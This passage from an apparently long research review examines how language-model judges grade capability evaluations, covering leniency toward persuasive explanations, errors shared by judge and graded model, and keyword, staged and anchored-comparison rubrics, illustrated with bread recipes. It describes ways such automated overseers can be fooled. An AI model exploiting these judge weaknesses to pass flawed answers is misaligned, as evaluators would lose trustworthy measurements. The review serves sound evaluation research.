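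Knowing the right answer only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations of wrong ones. Cai and colleagues also paired deliberately wrong answers with 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time on average. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation and 77% when there was a persuasive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all 70 questions correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by about 6 percentage points. This fits the evidence from commit-first judging that a judge can miss errors it has the knowledge to find.

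### Whether stronger judges resist

The effect varied greatly between judges. The table shows the changes that a plain justification caused in seven of the 14 judges. They are ordered by how often they answered the study's questions correctly themselves.

| Judge | Own accuracy | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | −0.06 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | +0.12 | +0.10 |
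| GPT-5.4 | 59% | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50% | −0.60 | +0.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 49% | −1.01 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47% | +0.04 | +0.50 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 41% | −0.39 | +0.21 |

None of the six proprietary models shifted more than 0.2 toward leniency in this condition, whereas the eight open models shifted by 0.28 to 1.01. Within the Qwen family, the shift fell from 1.01 for the smallest model to 0.60 for the largest, but the smallest Gemma model shifted slightly less than the largest. A judge's own accuracy was also a poor predictor of its shift, since GPT-5.6 Luna got fewer than half of the questions right and hardly shifted.

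Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the only two judges that did not become more lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro became very slightly stricter, by almost the same amount whether the explanation was plausible or empty, so the content seems to have made no difference. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but part of the improvement also appeared with an empty explanation, which contained no information about the answer. With only 180 questions, a change in a single judge's d′ is uncertain. Plausible explanations did sway GPT-5.6 Luna on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs.

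These results come from questions about images, and Cai and colleagues set the judges' reasoning to the lowest level available, so a judge that reasons at length about a written procedure may do better. But when they asked judges to reason before giving a verdict, the explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers.

In another variation, the researchers merged the answer and its explanation into a single text. The explanation then raised the average rating of wrong answers by 20% to 23% of the scale, compared with about 14% when the two were separate. This variation is closer to a long-form task, because a model writing a procedure usually gives the instructions and the reasons for them in a single text.

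If a judge's main problem is leniency, telling it to be stricter should help. Cai and colleagues gave this instruction to ten judges that were shown persuasive explanations, and the share of wrong answers the judges rejected rose by a quarter. Asking the judges to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. But the stricter instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points and lowered that of another open model, InternVL3.5-8B, by one point, so an evaluator has to test the instruction on the judge they plan to use.

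### Leniency in judges that have the right answer

A judge can still be lenient when it has a correct answer to compare with. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as judges of solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. Each judge saw the correct answer and graded almost 65,000 solutions per setting. The best judge was nearly 90% accurate.

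About 60% to 65% of the top three judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. If most of the solutions were right, that share understates how lenient the judges were. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 solutions are right and a judge makes 105 errors, 66 of them by accepting wrong solutions. It accepts 66 of the 200 wrong solutions, or 33%, but rejects only 39 of the 800 right ones, or about 5%. Its signal-detection criterion would be about −0.6, where a negative value means a bias toward accepting.

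Laddha and colleagues also compared one-word verdicts, for which they told the judge to look only at the final answer, with verdicts given after step-by-step reasoning. On GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B was 96.0% accurate with one-word verdicts but only 85.5% accurate when it reasoned first. The additional errors were concentrated in solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the plausible steps and accepted the wrong answer, although it had been given the correct one.

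Phi-4, the most accurate judge overall, had the same trouble to a lesser degree, falling from 97.0% to 90.3% on the same problems. But reasoning helped on questions where the judge had more to work out. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. This is a dilemma for judging laboratory procedures, because the judge has to think through each step to find the errors but may adopt the answer's mistaken reasoning as it does so.

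Seemingly harmless grading instructions could change a weak judge's verdicts considerably. When Laddha and colleagues told judges to be lenient and give partial credit, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 86.8% to 76.6% because it began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. The stronger Qwen3-14B lost only 0.1 percentage points. Strict instructions caused the opposite error in Phi-4-mini, which lost almost 12 points when it reasoned before giving a verdict because it began to reject correct solutions.

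### Cues that stand in for correctness

A judge that can't check a step directly may rely on features that often accompany correct work, such as specific numbers. An instruction to let bread dough rise for 75 minutes at 26 °C sounds more expert than one to leave it somewhere warm, whether or not the figures are right. Cai and colleagues came closest to testing this with a persuasion technique that fills the explanation with information. It reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 14.4 points, only slightly more than the average of 12.7 for all 41 techniques. Cai and colleagues also cite Zou and colleagues (2026), who found that judges preferred more informative answers even when these contradicted the image.

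Stronger judges can reject a wrong number if they have learned the right one, which may be why the models in Li and colleagues' protocol test differed most on wrong parameters and reagents. A precise wrong value doesn't help a judge that hasn't learned the right one, but the judge may still treat the precision as a sign of expertise.

The evidence on length is mixed. Zheng and colleagues described a bias toward wordy answers in an early study of language models as judges (2023). In Cai and colleagues' experiment, however, adding an empty explanation made the judges slightly stricter, so extra text alone did not earn credit. Extra text may still earn credit in a long procedure, where it usually adds detail. Cai and colleagues also cite Tu and colleagues (2026), who found that fluent reasoning can mislead even strong judges.

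Orderly writing also seems to earn credit only when its content is relevant. All 14 judges became stricter when they read explanations taken from other questions, even though these were fluent and human raters gave them 4.1 out of 5 for readability, compared with almost 4.8 for the plausible explanations. Cai and colleagues did not vary headings, numbered steps or other layout, so their results don't show whether a neatly arranged procedure gets more credit than the same steps in a plain paragraph.

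Three language models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each of the 41 techniques produced, and these ratings did not correlate with how far the technique swayed the judges. A plain justification worked as well as a persuasive argument. The effective explanations all gave specific reasons for the answer, and the judges apparently gave those reasons too much weight without checking them against the image.

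The explanations from other questions also tested whether familiar vocabulary would persuade the judges, because they used the language of the same field. All 14 judges became stricter, so familiar terms alone did not persuade them. This is less reassuring for long-form tasks, where even a wrong answer is nearly always about the right subject. For example, the faulty instructions for purifying table salt use the same terms as instructions that work for alum.

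### False beliefs that judge and answer share

A wrong step can also look right because the judge learned the same mistake in training. For example, many recipes falsely claim that searing meat seals in its juices. A model trained on these recipes may include the claim in a recipe it writes, and a judge trained on similar text will probably give the step credit. Stricter instructions would not help much, because the step does not look doubtful to the judge.

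Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Among 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 71 models answering another set of 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and about 33%.

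When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they shared a developer or architecture. More accurate models were also more likely to give the same wrong answer, even when their developers and architectures differed. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

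Kim and colleagues tested how shared errors affect grading by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly. Both get the other 20 wrong but give the same wrong answer on 12 of them, so the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60. Now suppose a stronger model answers the same 80 questions correctly and 10 more. The judge marks those 10 wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer on 6 of the remaining 10, so the stronger model scores 86 instead of 90. Kim and colleagues found that judges did overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones.

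The underrating is partly a result of the design, in which the judge accepted only answers that matched its own. A judge that reads a written procedure can accept a method it would not have chosen, so it may also overrate a stronger model. Wang's judges, for instance, passed a larger share of wrong solutions from the larger of two models than from the smaller.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, let the judges read free-text answers and decide without a reference answer whether they were right. They tested nine judges on the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. To measure how similar a judge and a model were, they had both answer the same questions in multiple-choice form and compared how often they agreed with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

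similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on 3%, so the expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. Independent models have a similarity of 0. Goel and colleagues' full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

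All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice test (51% compared with 41%). Similarity and score were still correlated after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. The relationship was generally weaker for larger judges, so stronger judges are somewhat less biased in this way.

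Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. A more capable judge has fewer false beliefs, but other capable models, including the one it grades, are more likely to share those that remain. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the similarity measures come from multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect could be quite different in current models writing procedures. Goel and colleagues note that their results are correlational and do not show that similarity causes the higher scores. More recently, Laddha and colleagues similarly found that their best judges shared most of their mistakes.

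### An early case from chemistry

*ChemCrow* (2023) described an early disagreement between a language-model judge and human chemists. ChemCrow is a system that gives a language model access to chemistry tools. The researchers compared it with plain GPT-4, which they had instructed to act as an expert chemist, on tasks that expert chemists helped design. A panel of chemists and a GPT-4 evaluator then graded the answers. The chemists, who graded partly on the correctness of the chemistry, strongly preferred ChemCrow, but the evaluator's grades showed a different pattern.

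GPT-4 was grading its own answers as well as ChemCrow's, so shared false beliefs and plausible explanations may both have contributed to the disagreement. A difference in preferences isn't enough to separate these causes. That would require measuring how often GPT-4 accepts answers known to be right or wrong.

Models now know much more chemistry than GPT-4 did in 2023, and evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute give their judges detailed scoring rules. An evaluator repeating the comparison today could also choose a judge from a different developer, so that no model grades its own answers. Goel and colleagues' results suggest this would remove only part of the bias, because capable models from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

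## What grading rubrics catch and miss

Even a weak judge can mark down an answer that recommends purifying table salt by cooling a hot solution if the rubric includes a rule that this method does not work. How many errors a judge finds this way depends on how people or models built the rubric and how the judge has to apply it.

### Counting keywords

Sharma and colleagues (2025) built the keyword rubric that did so badly in the planted-error test. According to *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa and colleagues), a version of Claude 3.6 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote many high-quality answers to each task. The technical terms that recurred in those answers, such as temperatures, pressures and reagents, became the list the judge checks each new answer against.

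Suppose someone used this method on recipes for white bread and got eight items: 500 g of flour, 350 g of water, 10 g of salt, 7 g of dried yeast, 10 minutes of kneading, letting the dough rise at 26 °C, an oven at 230 °C, and 35 minutes of baking. The table shows how six recipes would score.

| Recipe | Items found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 8 of 8 | Good loaf |
| Bakes the dough first and proves it afterwards | 8 of 8 | Dense, flat loaf |
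| Dissolves the yeast in boiling water | 8 of 8 | Dense, flat loaf |
| Leaves out the yeast | 7 of 8 | Dense, flat loaf |
| Sets the oven to 225 °C | 7 of 8 | Good loaf |
| Sourdough, with a starter and a night in the fridge | 3 of 8 | Good loaf |

The recipe that bakes before proving gets full marks because the list doesn't specify the order of steps. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that some real answers also scored highly even though their steps were in a physically implausible order. The third recipe loses no points for using boiling water, which kills the yeast, because no item on the list covers it. A recipe that leaves out the yeast loses one point, the same as one that sets the oven 5 °C too cool. The sourdough recipe works but scores lowest because it uses a method that the collected recipes did not.

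The judge's own knowledge hardly affects grading with this rubric. A judge may be able to recognize that boiling water kills yeast, but it only checks the answer for eight listed items, which a simple text search could do almost as well. This helps explain why the rubric caught only 10.5% of the planted mistakes. It can catch a mistake only if the wrong value replaces a listed one that appears nowhere else in the answer.

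Longer answers have more chances to include the terms a keyword rubric lists, so the rubric's score may partly measure length. Kaunismaa and colleagues showed chemistry experts 120 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was more likely to work. The keyword rubric matched the experts' choice on 75% of the pairs. Choosing the longer answer matched it on 72%, or about four fewer pairs.

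The list can also include mistakes from the answers it came from. If most of the collected recipes gave a proving temperature that kills yeast, that temperature would go on the list, and a correct recipe would lose a point for leaving it out. Keeping only recurring terms removes one-off mistakes, but not those the model makes regularly. Even when the model is right, the list describes the method the model usually gives, which may be why keyword rubrics gave low scores to published procedures that experts had checked.

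### A staged rubric for petunias

The UK AI Security Institute's judge uses a staged rubric written by experts, with levels from 0 to 10. In the petunia task, the judge first checks whether the plan identifies the enzyme that the pesticide disables, and then whether it puts the gene for a resistant version of that enzyme into the chloroplast DNA. A plan that does both earns at least 1 point. Higher levels require a workable laboratory method and troubleshooting advice.

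The judge goes through the levels in order, stops at the first unmet requirement, and returns the highest level at which the plan meets every requirement. A plan that puts the gene into the cell nucleus therefore stays at the bottom of the scale, however good the rest of it is. This solves keyword rubrics' problem with severity. It can also solve the problem of order if the experts make order a requirement. For example, a staged bread rubric could put "proves the dough before baking" at a low level, and the second recipe in the table would then fail.

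Pencharz and colleagues intend the final score, the median of ten gradings, to reflect the probability that the plan would work as written. A 5 is the threshold for a feasible plan, and a 10 means almost certain success. A small group of experts decided which requirements correspond to which probability, and Pencharz and colleagues would prefer a consensus among more experts.

Stopping at the first unmet requirement discards information about the rest of the plan. Two plans that lack the same component may both score 2, even if adding it would raise one to 3 and the other to 8. To tell such plans apart, the judge also gives partial credit, with 1 to 4 points for each requirement met anywhere in the rubric. Partial credit shows how close a model is to a good plan, but as with a keyword score, a plan can collect many points and still lack something essential.

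Two models did particularly well on the petunia task. The judge rated 86% of the plans by OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible, and 61% of those by a late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts checked a small sample of the plans rated feasible and lowered more than 70% of the grades. The institute's usual sample is five plans per task, each graded by two experts, so the percentage is only a rough estimate. A lowered grade also doesn't necessarily fall below 5, the minimum for a feasible plan. If all the lowered grades fell below 5, and the sample was typical of o1-preview's plans, the share of its plans rated feasible would drop from 86% to less than 26%.

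### The unnamed vector

Many of the lowered grades came from a dispute about one requirement. To get a gene into a chloroplast, a biologist attaches it to a vector, a piece of DNA that carries it in. The rubric required the plan to name the vector. Many plans mentioned only a generic chloroplast vector, which the judge tended to accept but the experts did not.

A judge needs no knowledge of biology to see that a plan names no vector, so this part of the gap came from how strictly the judge applied the rubric. The stopping rule could magnify such errors, because a judge that accepts an unmet requirement continues to the next level and may add several points for later details that an expert would never have reached.

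The judge's reading may have been the more sensible one. A trained biologist can choose a suitable vector unaided, though a beginner may not be able to. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the vector makes the plan more likely to succeed, and how much detail a human expert would give in reply to such a general request. They can delete the requirement if the name is unnecessary, or state in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong if the name is essential, which leaves the judge less room for interpretation. They found such problems hard to foresee because the problems tend to appear only when newer models write more detailed plans.

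The experts in this check graded strictly by the rubric. They had no reason to lower a grade for an error that the rubric didn't cover, so the figure of more than 70% mostly measures how well the judge applied the rubric. Errors outside the rubric could make the true share of failing plans even higher. Because the experts saw only plans that the judge had passed, they could not find any working plans that it had wrongly failed.

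### Crediting what isn't there

Accepting a generic vector is a mild form of crediting an answer with something it doesn't contain. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured how often a judge does this. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts, so that the facts in each answer were known. Zhu replaced some of the missing facts with different statements on the same topic, so that the judge couldn't rely on length or subject matter. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, decided whether each answer included each fact on its checklist.

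The judge accepted 10.4% of the absent facts (about 84) and rejected 0.1% of those that were present (one). These figures cover 180 answers, because the judge's output for the other 30 could not be read as ten clear verdicts.

One answer about how a refrigerator works included the refrigerant cooling as it expands, but not the valve in which this happens. The judge gave credit for the valve anyway. A judge's knowledge of refrigerators may fill such gaps, making its grading more lenient. The judge did not accept a false statement in the same answer, that evaporation releases heat into the refrigerator. A missing step is harder to catch because it leaves no incorrect text to flag.

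Despite this leniency, the judge's total scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true totals, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. But if an answer needed five facts to pass, the judge would make the wrong decision on 13 of the 180 answers, in at least 12 cases by passing an answer that should have failed. An evaluator who looked only at the correlation would probably be satisfied with the judge despite these errors.

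Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. An evaluator who knows the right verdicts for a sample of answers can find such lines and rewrite them, as the UK institute could with its requirement about the vector. Zhu tested only one judge, and the facts appeared word for word in the answers that contained them. Real answers express the same facts in many ways, so Zhu expects a realistic rubric to produce more errors.

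Some judge models are stricter than human raters. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, the judge rejected 15% of the answers that human raters accepted and passed only 3% of those they rejected. It marked some factually correct answers wrong because they lacked detail. The disagreement over the petunia plans was also about how much detail to require, but there the judge was more lenient.

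### A legal exam that no model passed

The largest gap between a judge model and human examiners comes from an exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write a legal judgment under exam conditions. The official examining committee graded the judgments. GPT-4o, given the correct legal analysis, then graded them against criteria taken from the committee's documents.

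The scores in each cell are for GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a smaller Polish model, in that order.

| Criterion | Maximum | Committee | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment | 20 | 18, 10, 1 | 15, 18, 15 |
| Use of legal provisions | 30 | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5, 8, 4 | 27, 27, 25 |
| Logic of the reasoning | 10 | 7, 5, 0 | 10, 9, 9 |
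| Language and style | 10 | 7, 7, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Total | 100 | 37, 30, 8 | 88, 90, 85 |

To pass, a candidate needs at least 50 points and no cardinal errors, which are mistakes serious enough to fail the candidate on their own. By the committee's grading, all three models scored below 50 and made at least one cardinal error. The judge would have passed all three easily, and its scores spanned only 5 points, compared with 29 for the committee's.

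The judge and the committee agreed most closely on language and style, which a grader can assess from the text alone. They disagreed most on legal provisions, where the models had cited articles that do not exist or do not apply. The criterion required existing, necessary and applicable laws, so the judge had to check each citation against the correct analysis. It gave every answer 28 points, which suggests that it mainly checked whether citations were present. The judge also missed errors that can be spotted without legal training. It gave Bielik's judgment 15 of 20 points for structure, even though the judgment was dated before the appeal it decided.

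The writing was plausible enough that the texts seemed legally sound to the examiners too at first glance, and they found the faults on closer reading. The experiment shows that a judge model can award high marks to answers that contradict the correct analysis, even when it has been given that analysis. Because the experiment used only three answers and a single judge model from 2024, it can't show how often gaps this large occur.

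*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, recommends, based on the Polish exam, that rubric writers define cardinal errors in advance and either deduct points for them or cap the grade. The eight criteria given to GPT-4o contained no such rule, so good language could partly make up for legal errors. A staged rubric has a cap built in. Nobody has tested whether a cap would have helped here, and it can take effect only if the judge notices the error.

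Task-specific rubrics usually bring judges closer to human graders. Nagl describes a study of German law exams that measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving GPT-5 both the grading scheme and a sample solution raised its agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so even a good rubric needs testing with each new judge.

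### RAND's two studies

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reported more favourable results for judges in biology. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a judge to grade instructions that 11 models wrote for common laboratory techniques. In preliminary checks, the judge scored answers about as well as human experts using the same rubrics. The researchers called for a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. They also said the order of steps was one of the difficulties in writing the rubrics.

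Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of using a rubric. The simplest puts the whole rubric into a single prompt. In the second, a model first rewrites the rubric. The third asks about each item separately and adds up the yes-or-no verdicts. The fourth has a model divide the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria, and the fifth uses software to search for a better prompt. They tested five judge models on four sets of answers that experts had graded: school essays, replies to harmful requests, answers to specialised biology questions, and AI agents' attempts at a computational biology task.

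They measured how far the judge's score was from the experts' score on average, as a share of the scale:

error = average of |judge's score − experts' score| / length of the scale

The single prompt usually did best or close to it, with an error of 4% to 13% across the four collections when GPT-4.1 was the judge. Letting a model rewrite the rubric made no clear difference on essays, but on replies to harmful requests it raised the error from 10–15% to 44–52%, depending on the judge. Dev and colleagues suspect that the longer rubrics added noise.

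The biology questions show most clearly how a rubric interacts with the judge's capability. Each of the 48 questions had its own rubric of up to 22 items.

| Judge | Error with the whole rubric in one prompt | Error with one item at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26% | 16% |

The weakest judge's error was more than twice the strongest's when the whole rubric was in one prompt, but all five judges had about the same error when they graded one item at a time. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement was large compared with the statistical uncertainty, but the pattern suggests that smaller judges have more trouble handling a long list than grading the individual items.

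People with little training in biology could also apply these rubrics. Three research assistants who had taken at most an introductory college course graded the same 48 answers, with an average error of 19%. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant once Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders. The assistants each took about four hours, at a cost of $240, compared with 16 seconds and 16 cents for GPT-4.1. The assistants could use the internet or AI tools, which may have helped. Still, the doctoral-level biologists who wrote the rubrics seem to have supplied most of the knowledge needed to grade with them.

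### How parity and leniency can both be true

RAND's results and the petunia check seem to conflict because they measure different things. Average error treats scores that are too high the same as scores that are too low. Suppose experts give five plans a 4 and another five a 6, on a scale where a plan needs a 5 to count as feasible. A judge that scores every plan a point too high passes all ten, while a judge that scores every plan a point too low passes only the five it should. Both judges have an average error of 10%, and their scores correlate perfectly with the experts' scores. To tell whether a model can write a feasible plan, an evaluator needs to know whether the judge's scores near the pass mark are too high or too low.

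Agreement between the judge and experts also depends on which answers are compared. RAND compared them on both good and bad answers, while the UK institute's experts saw only plans the judge had passed. Suppose 10 of 100 plans meet the requirements, and the judge correctly grades 90% of both the good and the bad plans. It passes 9 of the 10 good plans and 9 of the 90 bad ones. Experts would agree with it on 90% of all the plans but reject half of the 18 it passed.

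This can't fully explain the petunia result, because the judge passed most of the plans by the two best models. If the experts' lower grades mostly fell below 5, the judge must have passed a large share of failing plans. Lenient grading on a single requirement that many plans failed, like the one about the vector, could cause this even if the judge applied the rest of the rubric well.

The answers in RAND's biology test were probably also easier to grade because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them. Weak models tend to leave out whole items. A stronger model is more likely to write something that almost meets the requirement, such as a generic vector, and the verdict then depends on how strictly the judge interprets the requirement. Parity on a weak model's answers is therefore poor evidence of parity on a frontier model's.

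All these comparisons take the rubric as the standard. If a plan contains an error that isn't in the rubric, and both the judge and the expert ignore it, the comparison counts this as agreement. Two graders who used the bread list would both give the recipe with boiling water 8 out of 8.

### What the judge still has to know

Experts use a rubric to specify in advance what a working procedure must contain, which omissions are fatal and which values are acceptable. The judge then checks the answer against these requirements, which takes careful reading but less specialised knowledge. That is why research assistants could grade biology answers and weak judges did nearly as well as strong ones when they considered one rubric item at a time.

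Even matching an answer to a rubric takes some knowledge, since a judge has to recognise that 79 °F is the same as 26 °C, and that a baker who adds a levain is adding a sourdough starter. The judge needs to know much more when an answer departs from what the experts expected. A bread recipe with half the usual yeast and twice the proving time differs from the rubric in two places, but the bread will still rise because the changes compensate for each other. A recipe that makes only one of these changes may fail. A judge has to understand yeast to tell which recipe works, because it can't find out by comparing each value with the rubric separately.

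Legal examiners have a similar problem with what German law calls follow-on errors. If a candidate makes a wrong decision early on and then reasons correctly from it, the examiner is not allowed to penalise the same mistake again. The examiner therefore has to judge the later steps against the candidate's earlier choice, and no fixed list can anticipate every such choice. Similarly, when a recipe uses a cold prove, the proving time has to be judged against the temperature the baker has chosen. Nagl found no study that had tested automatic graders of legal answers on follow-on errors or on valid solutions missing from the rubric.

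Experts can extend a rubric, but this takes time. Nagl reports that in one Chinese collection of legal tasks, each task and its rubric took experts about three hours. Pencharz and colleagues needed several rounds of changes before their judge's grades correlated strongly with those of experts, and little of that work carried over to tasks in other fields. Models can write rubrics much faster, but Nagl reports that these fall short of rubrics by experts, and they can inherit mistakes, as keyword rubrics can. Each new generation of models also writes more detailed answers, with more steps that the rubric's writers did not foresee. The judge can assess those steps only from its own knowledge.

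## Grading by comparison with fixed answers

A judge can assess steps that no rubric mentions by comparing two answers to the same task and deciding, wherever they differ, which is more likely to work. Studies cited in *Who can we trust?* (2026) suggest that judges are more stable and closer to human opinion when they compare two answers than when they score one on its own. Comparing every model with every other takes too long, so evaluators often compare each model's answers with the same fixed answers, called anchors.

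In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa and colleagues developed anchored comparison, a version of this method for chemical procedures. The judges in the planted-error test used anchored comparison.

### The procedure

Steps 1 to 4 prepare a task, and steps 5 and 6 grade an answer to it.

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, write about seven answers to the task. A model compiles a keyword rubric from them.
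2. The two models write about 30 new answers. The five from each model that contain the most keywords become the first anchors.
3. A language model reads several anchors and names three or four subgoals that they share, with a percentage weight for each.
4. The two models write about 30 more answers, and the judge compares these with the first anchors. The five best from each model become the final ten anchors. Evaluators can repeat this step.
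5. The judge compares the new answer with an anchor, gives both a score from 1 to 5 on each subgoal, and works out a weighted average for each.
6. The evaluators subtract the anchor's score from the answer's and add 4. They average the results over several anchors and runs.

As a formula:

final score = 4 + average of (answer's score − anchor's score)

The scale runs from 0 to 8, and 4 means parity with the anchors.

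In step 5, the judge writes at least four short paragraphs per subgoal, each about one technical detail on which the answers differ. It must first give background on the detail, including which values would be acceptable. It then describes what each answer does and decides which is better. It rates the importance of the detail from 0 to 1 and gives the better answer a lead of at most that amount. This is a weaker form of commit-first judging, because the judge has already seen both answers when it writes the background.

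The instructions also address some weaknesses of keyword rubrics. Two values within the acceptable range count as equal, and steps have to be in a workable order. A wrong value counts as worse than no value, so an answer shouldn't gain from precise but incorrect numbers.

The judge has to grade the instructions as if an experienced chemist were following them. Kaunismaa and colleagues chose this reader because they worried that a judge grading for a beginner would give too much weight to simplicity and too little to correctness. But uplift evaluations mostly concern people with little skill, and an answer sufficient for a chemist may leave out something a beginner needs.

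### An example with bread

One of the bread recipes in the keyword example dissolved the yeast in boiling water and still scored 8 out of 8. Suppose a judge compares it with an anchor that uses lukewarm water but takes the loaf out of the oven too early.

| Subgoal | Weight | Recipe | Anchor | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the dough | 50% | 1 | 5 | Boiling water kills the yeast |
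| Proving | 20% | 4 | 4 | None |
| Baking | 30% | 4 | 3 | The anchor's baking time is too short |
| Weighted average | | 2.5 | 4.2 | |

The recipe scores 2.5 − 4.2 + 4 = 2.3. If it scores 2.7 against a second anchor, its final score is 2.5, well below parity.

Under anchored comparison, a recipe that sets the oven to 225 °C instead of 230 °C would lose no points, because both temperatures are reasonable. The sourdough recipe, which matched only three of the eight keywords, could score well if the judge can assess sourdough recipes correctly. Unlike a keyword rubric, anchored comparison relies on the judge's knowledge for every detail.

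The weighted average can hide a fatal error. Suppose another recipe is as good as the anchor except that it proves the dough at 80 °C, which also kills the yeast. If it scores 1 for proving and the anchor scores 5, the 4-point difference, weighted at 20%, lowers its total by only 0.8 points to 3.2. That is close to parity, although the bread will not rise. A recipe that works but is slightly worse than the anchor throughout could get the same score.

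The weights make this more likely because they reflect how many words the answers devote to each subgoal, and a short step can be as critical as a long one. The instructions warn the judge that a single wrong step may ruin the whole procedure and tell it to make the final scores match its overall judgement, so it may deduct more than the weights imply. But a staged rubric is better at preventing this, if its writers foresaw the error.

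### Does an anchor have to be correct?

Kaunismaa and colleagues argue that anchors do not have to be correct, because they serve only as a consistent point of comparison. In the example, the anchor's short baking time lowered its own score and so raised the recipe's. It would raise the score of any other recipe with a sensible baking time by about the same small amount, so the order of the recipes would stay the same.

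A mistake in a reference answer should do more damage than a mistake in an anchor, because the judge is meant to treat a reference as correct but to use its own knowledge in anchored comparison. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in grading by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Judges tended to go by their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference, although GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

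The argument is weaker when the answer and the anchor contain the same error. Under the instructions, the judge skips details on which the two agree, since these can't make one better than the other. If both recipes use boiling water, the error doesn't lower the score, and a recipe that produces a flat loaf can score 4. A recipe with lukewarm water would still score higher if the judge can identify that boiling water kills yeast, so the ranking can still be correct. But an evaluator of dangerous capabilities needs to know that the boiling-water recipe fails, and the score no longer shows this.

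Using several anchors helps only if some of them are right. In the example, the recipe loses 4 points for the boiling water on half of the total score, which lowers the total by 2 points. If six of the ten anchors contain the same mistake, the average loss shrinks to 0.8 points.

Shared errors are likely because models often give the same wrong answer, as Kim and colleagues found, and because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote half of the anchors as well as some of the answers under test. How evaluators choose the anchors may add to the problem. The first selection favours answers that contain what the models usually write, including their usual mistakes. The second favours answers that the judge rates highly, so errors it can't recognise may survive.

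The planted-error test can't show how much this matters, because Kaunismaa and colleagues didn't count a mistake if the judge noted that the other answer also contained it. To support their claim that anchors can be wrong, they cite a consistency experiment, which compared answers of different quality but did not introduce errors into anchors. A direct test would plant the same error in an answer and in some of its anchors, then measure how much of the penalty remains.

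### The test on published syntheses

Kaunismaa and colleagues provide the best evidence that imperfect anchors can work. They created 20 harmless tasks from articles in an organic chemistry journal whose procedures experts have checked. For each article, a model wrote a question that the published procedure would answer. The researchers then built anchors and keyword rubrics from model answers in the usual way, and graded the published procedure as if a model had written it.

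| Source of the answer | Anchored comparison (0 to 8) | Keywords found |
|---|---|---|
| Published procedures | 4.6 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9 | not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.6 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.8 | 40% |

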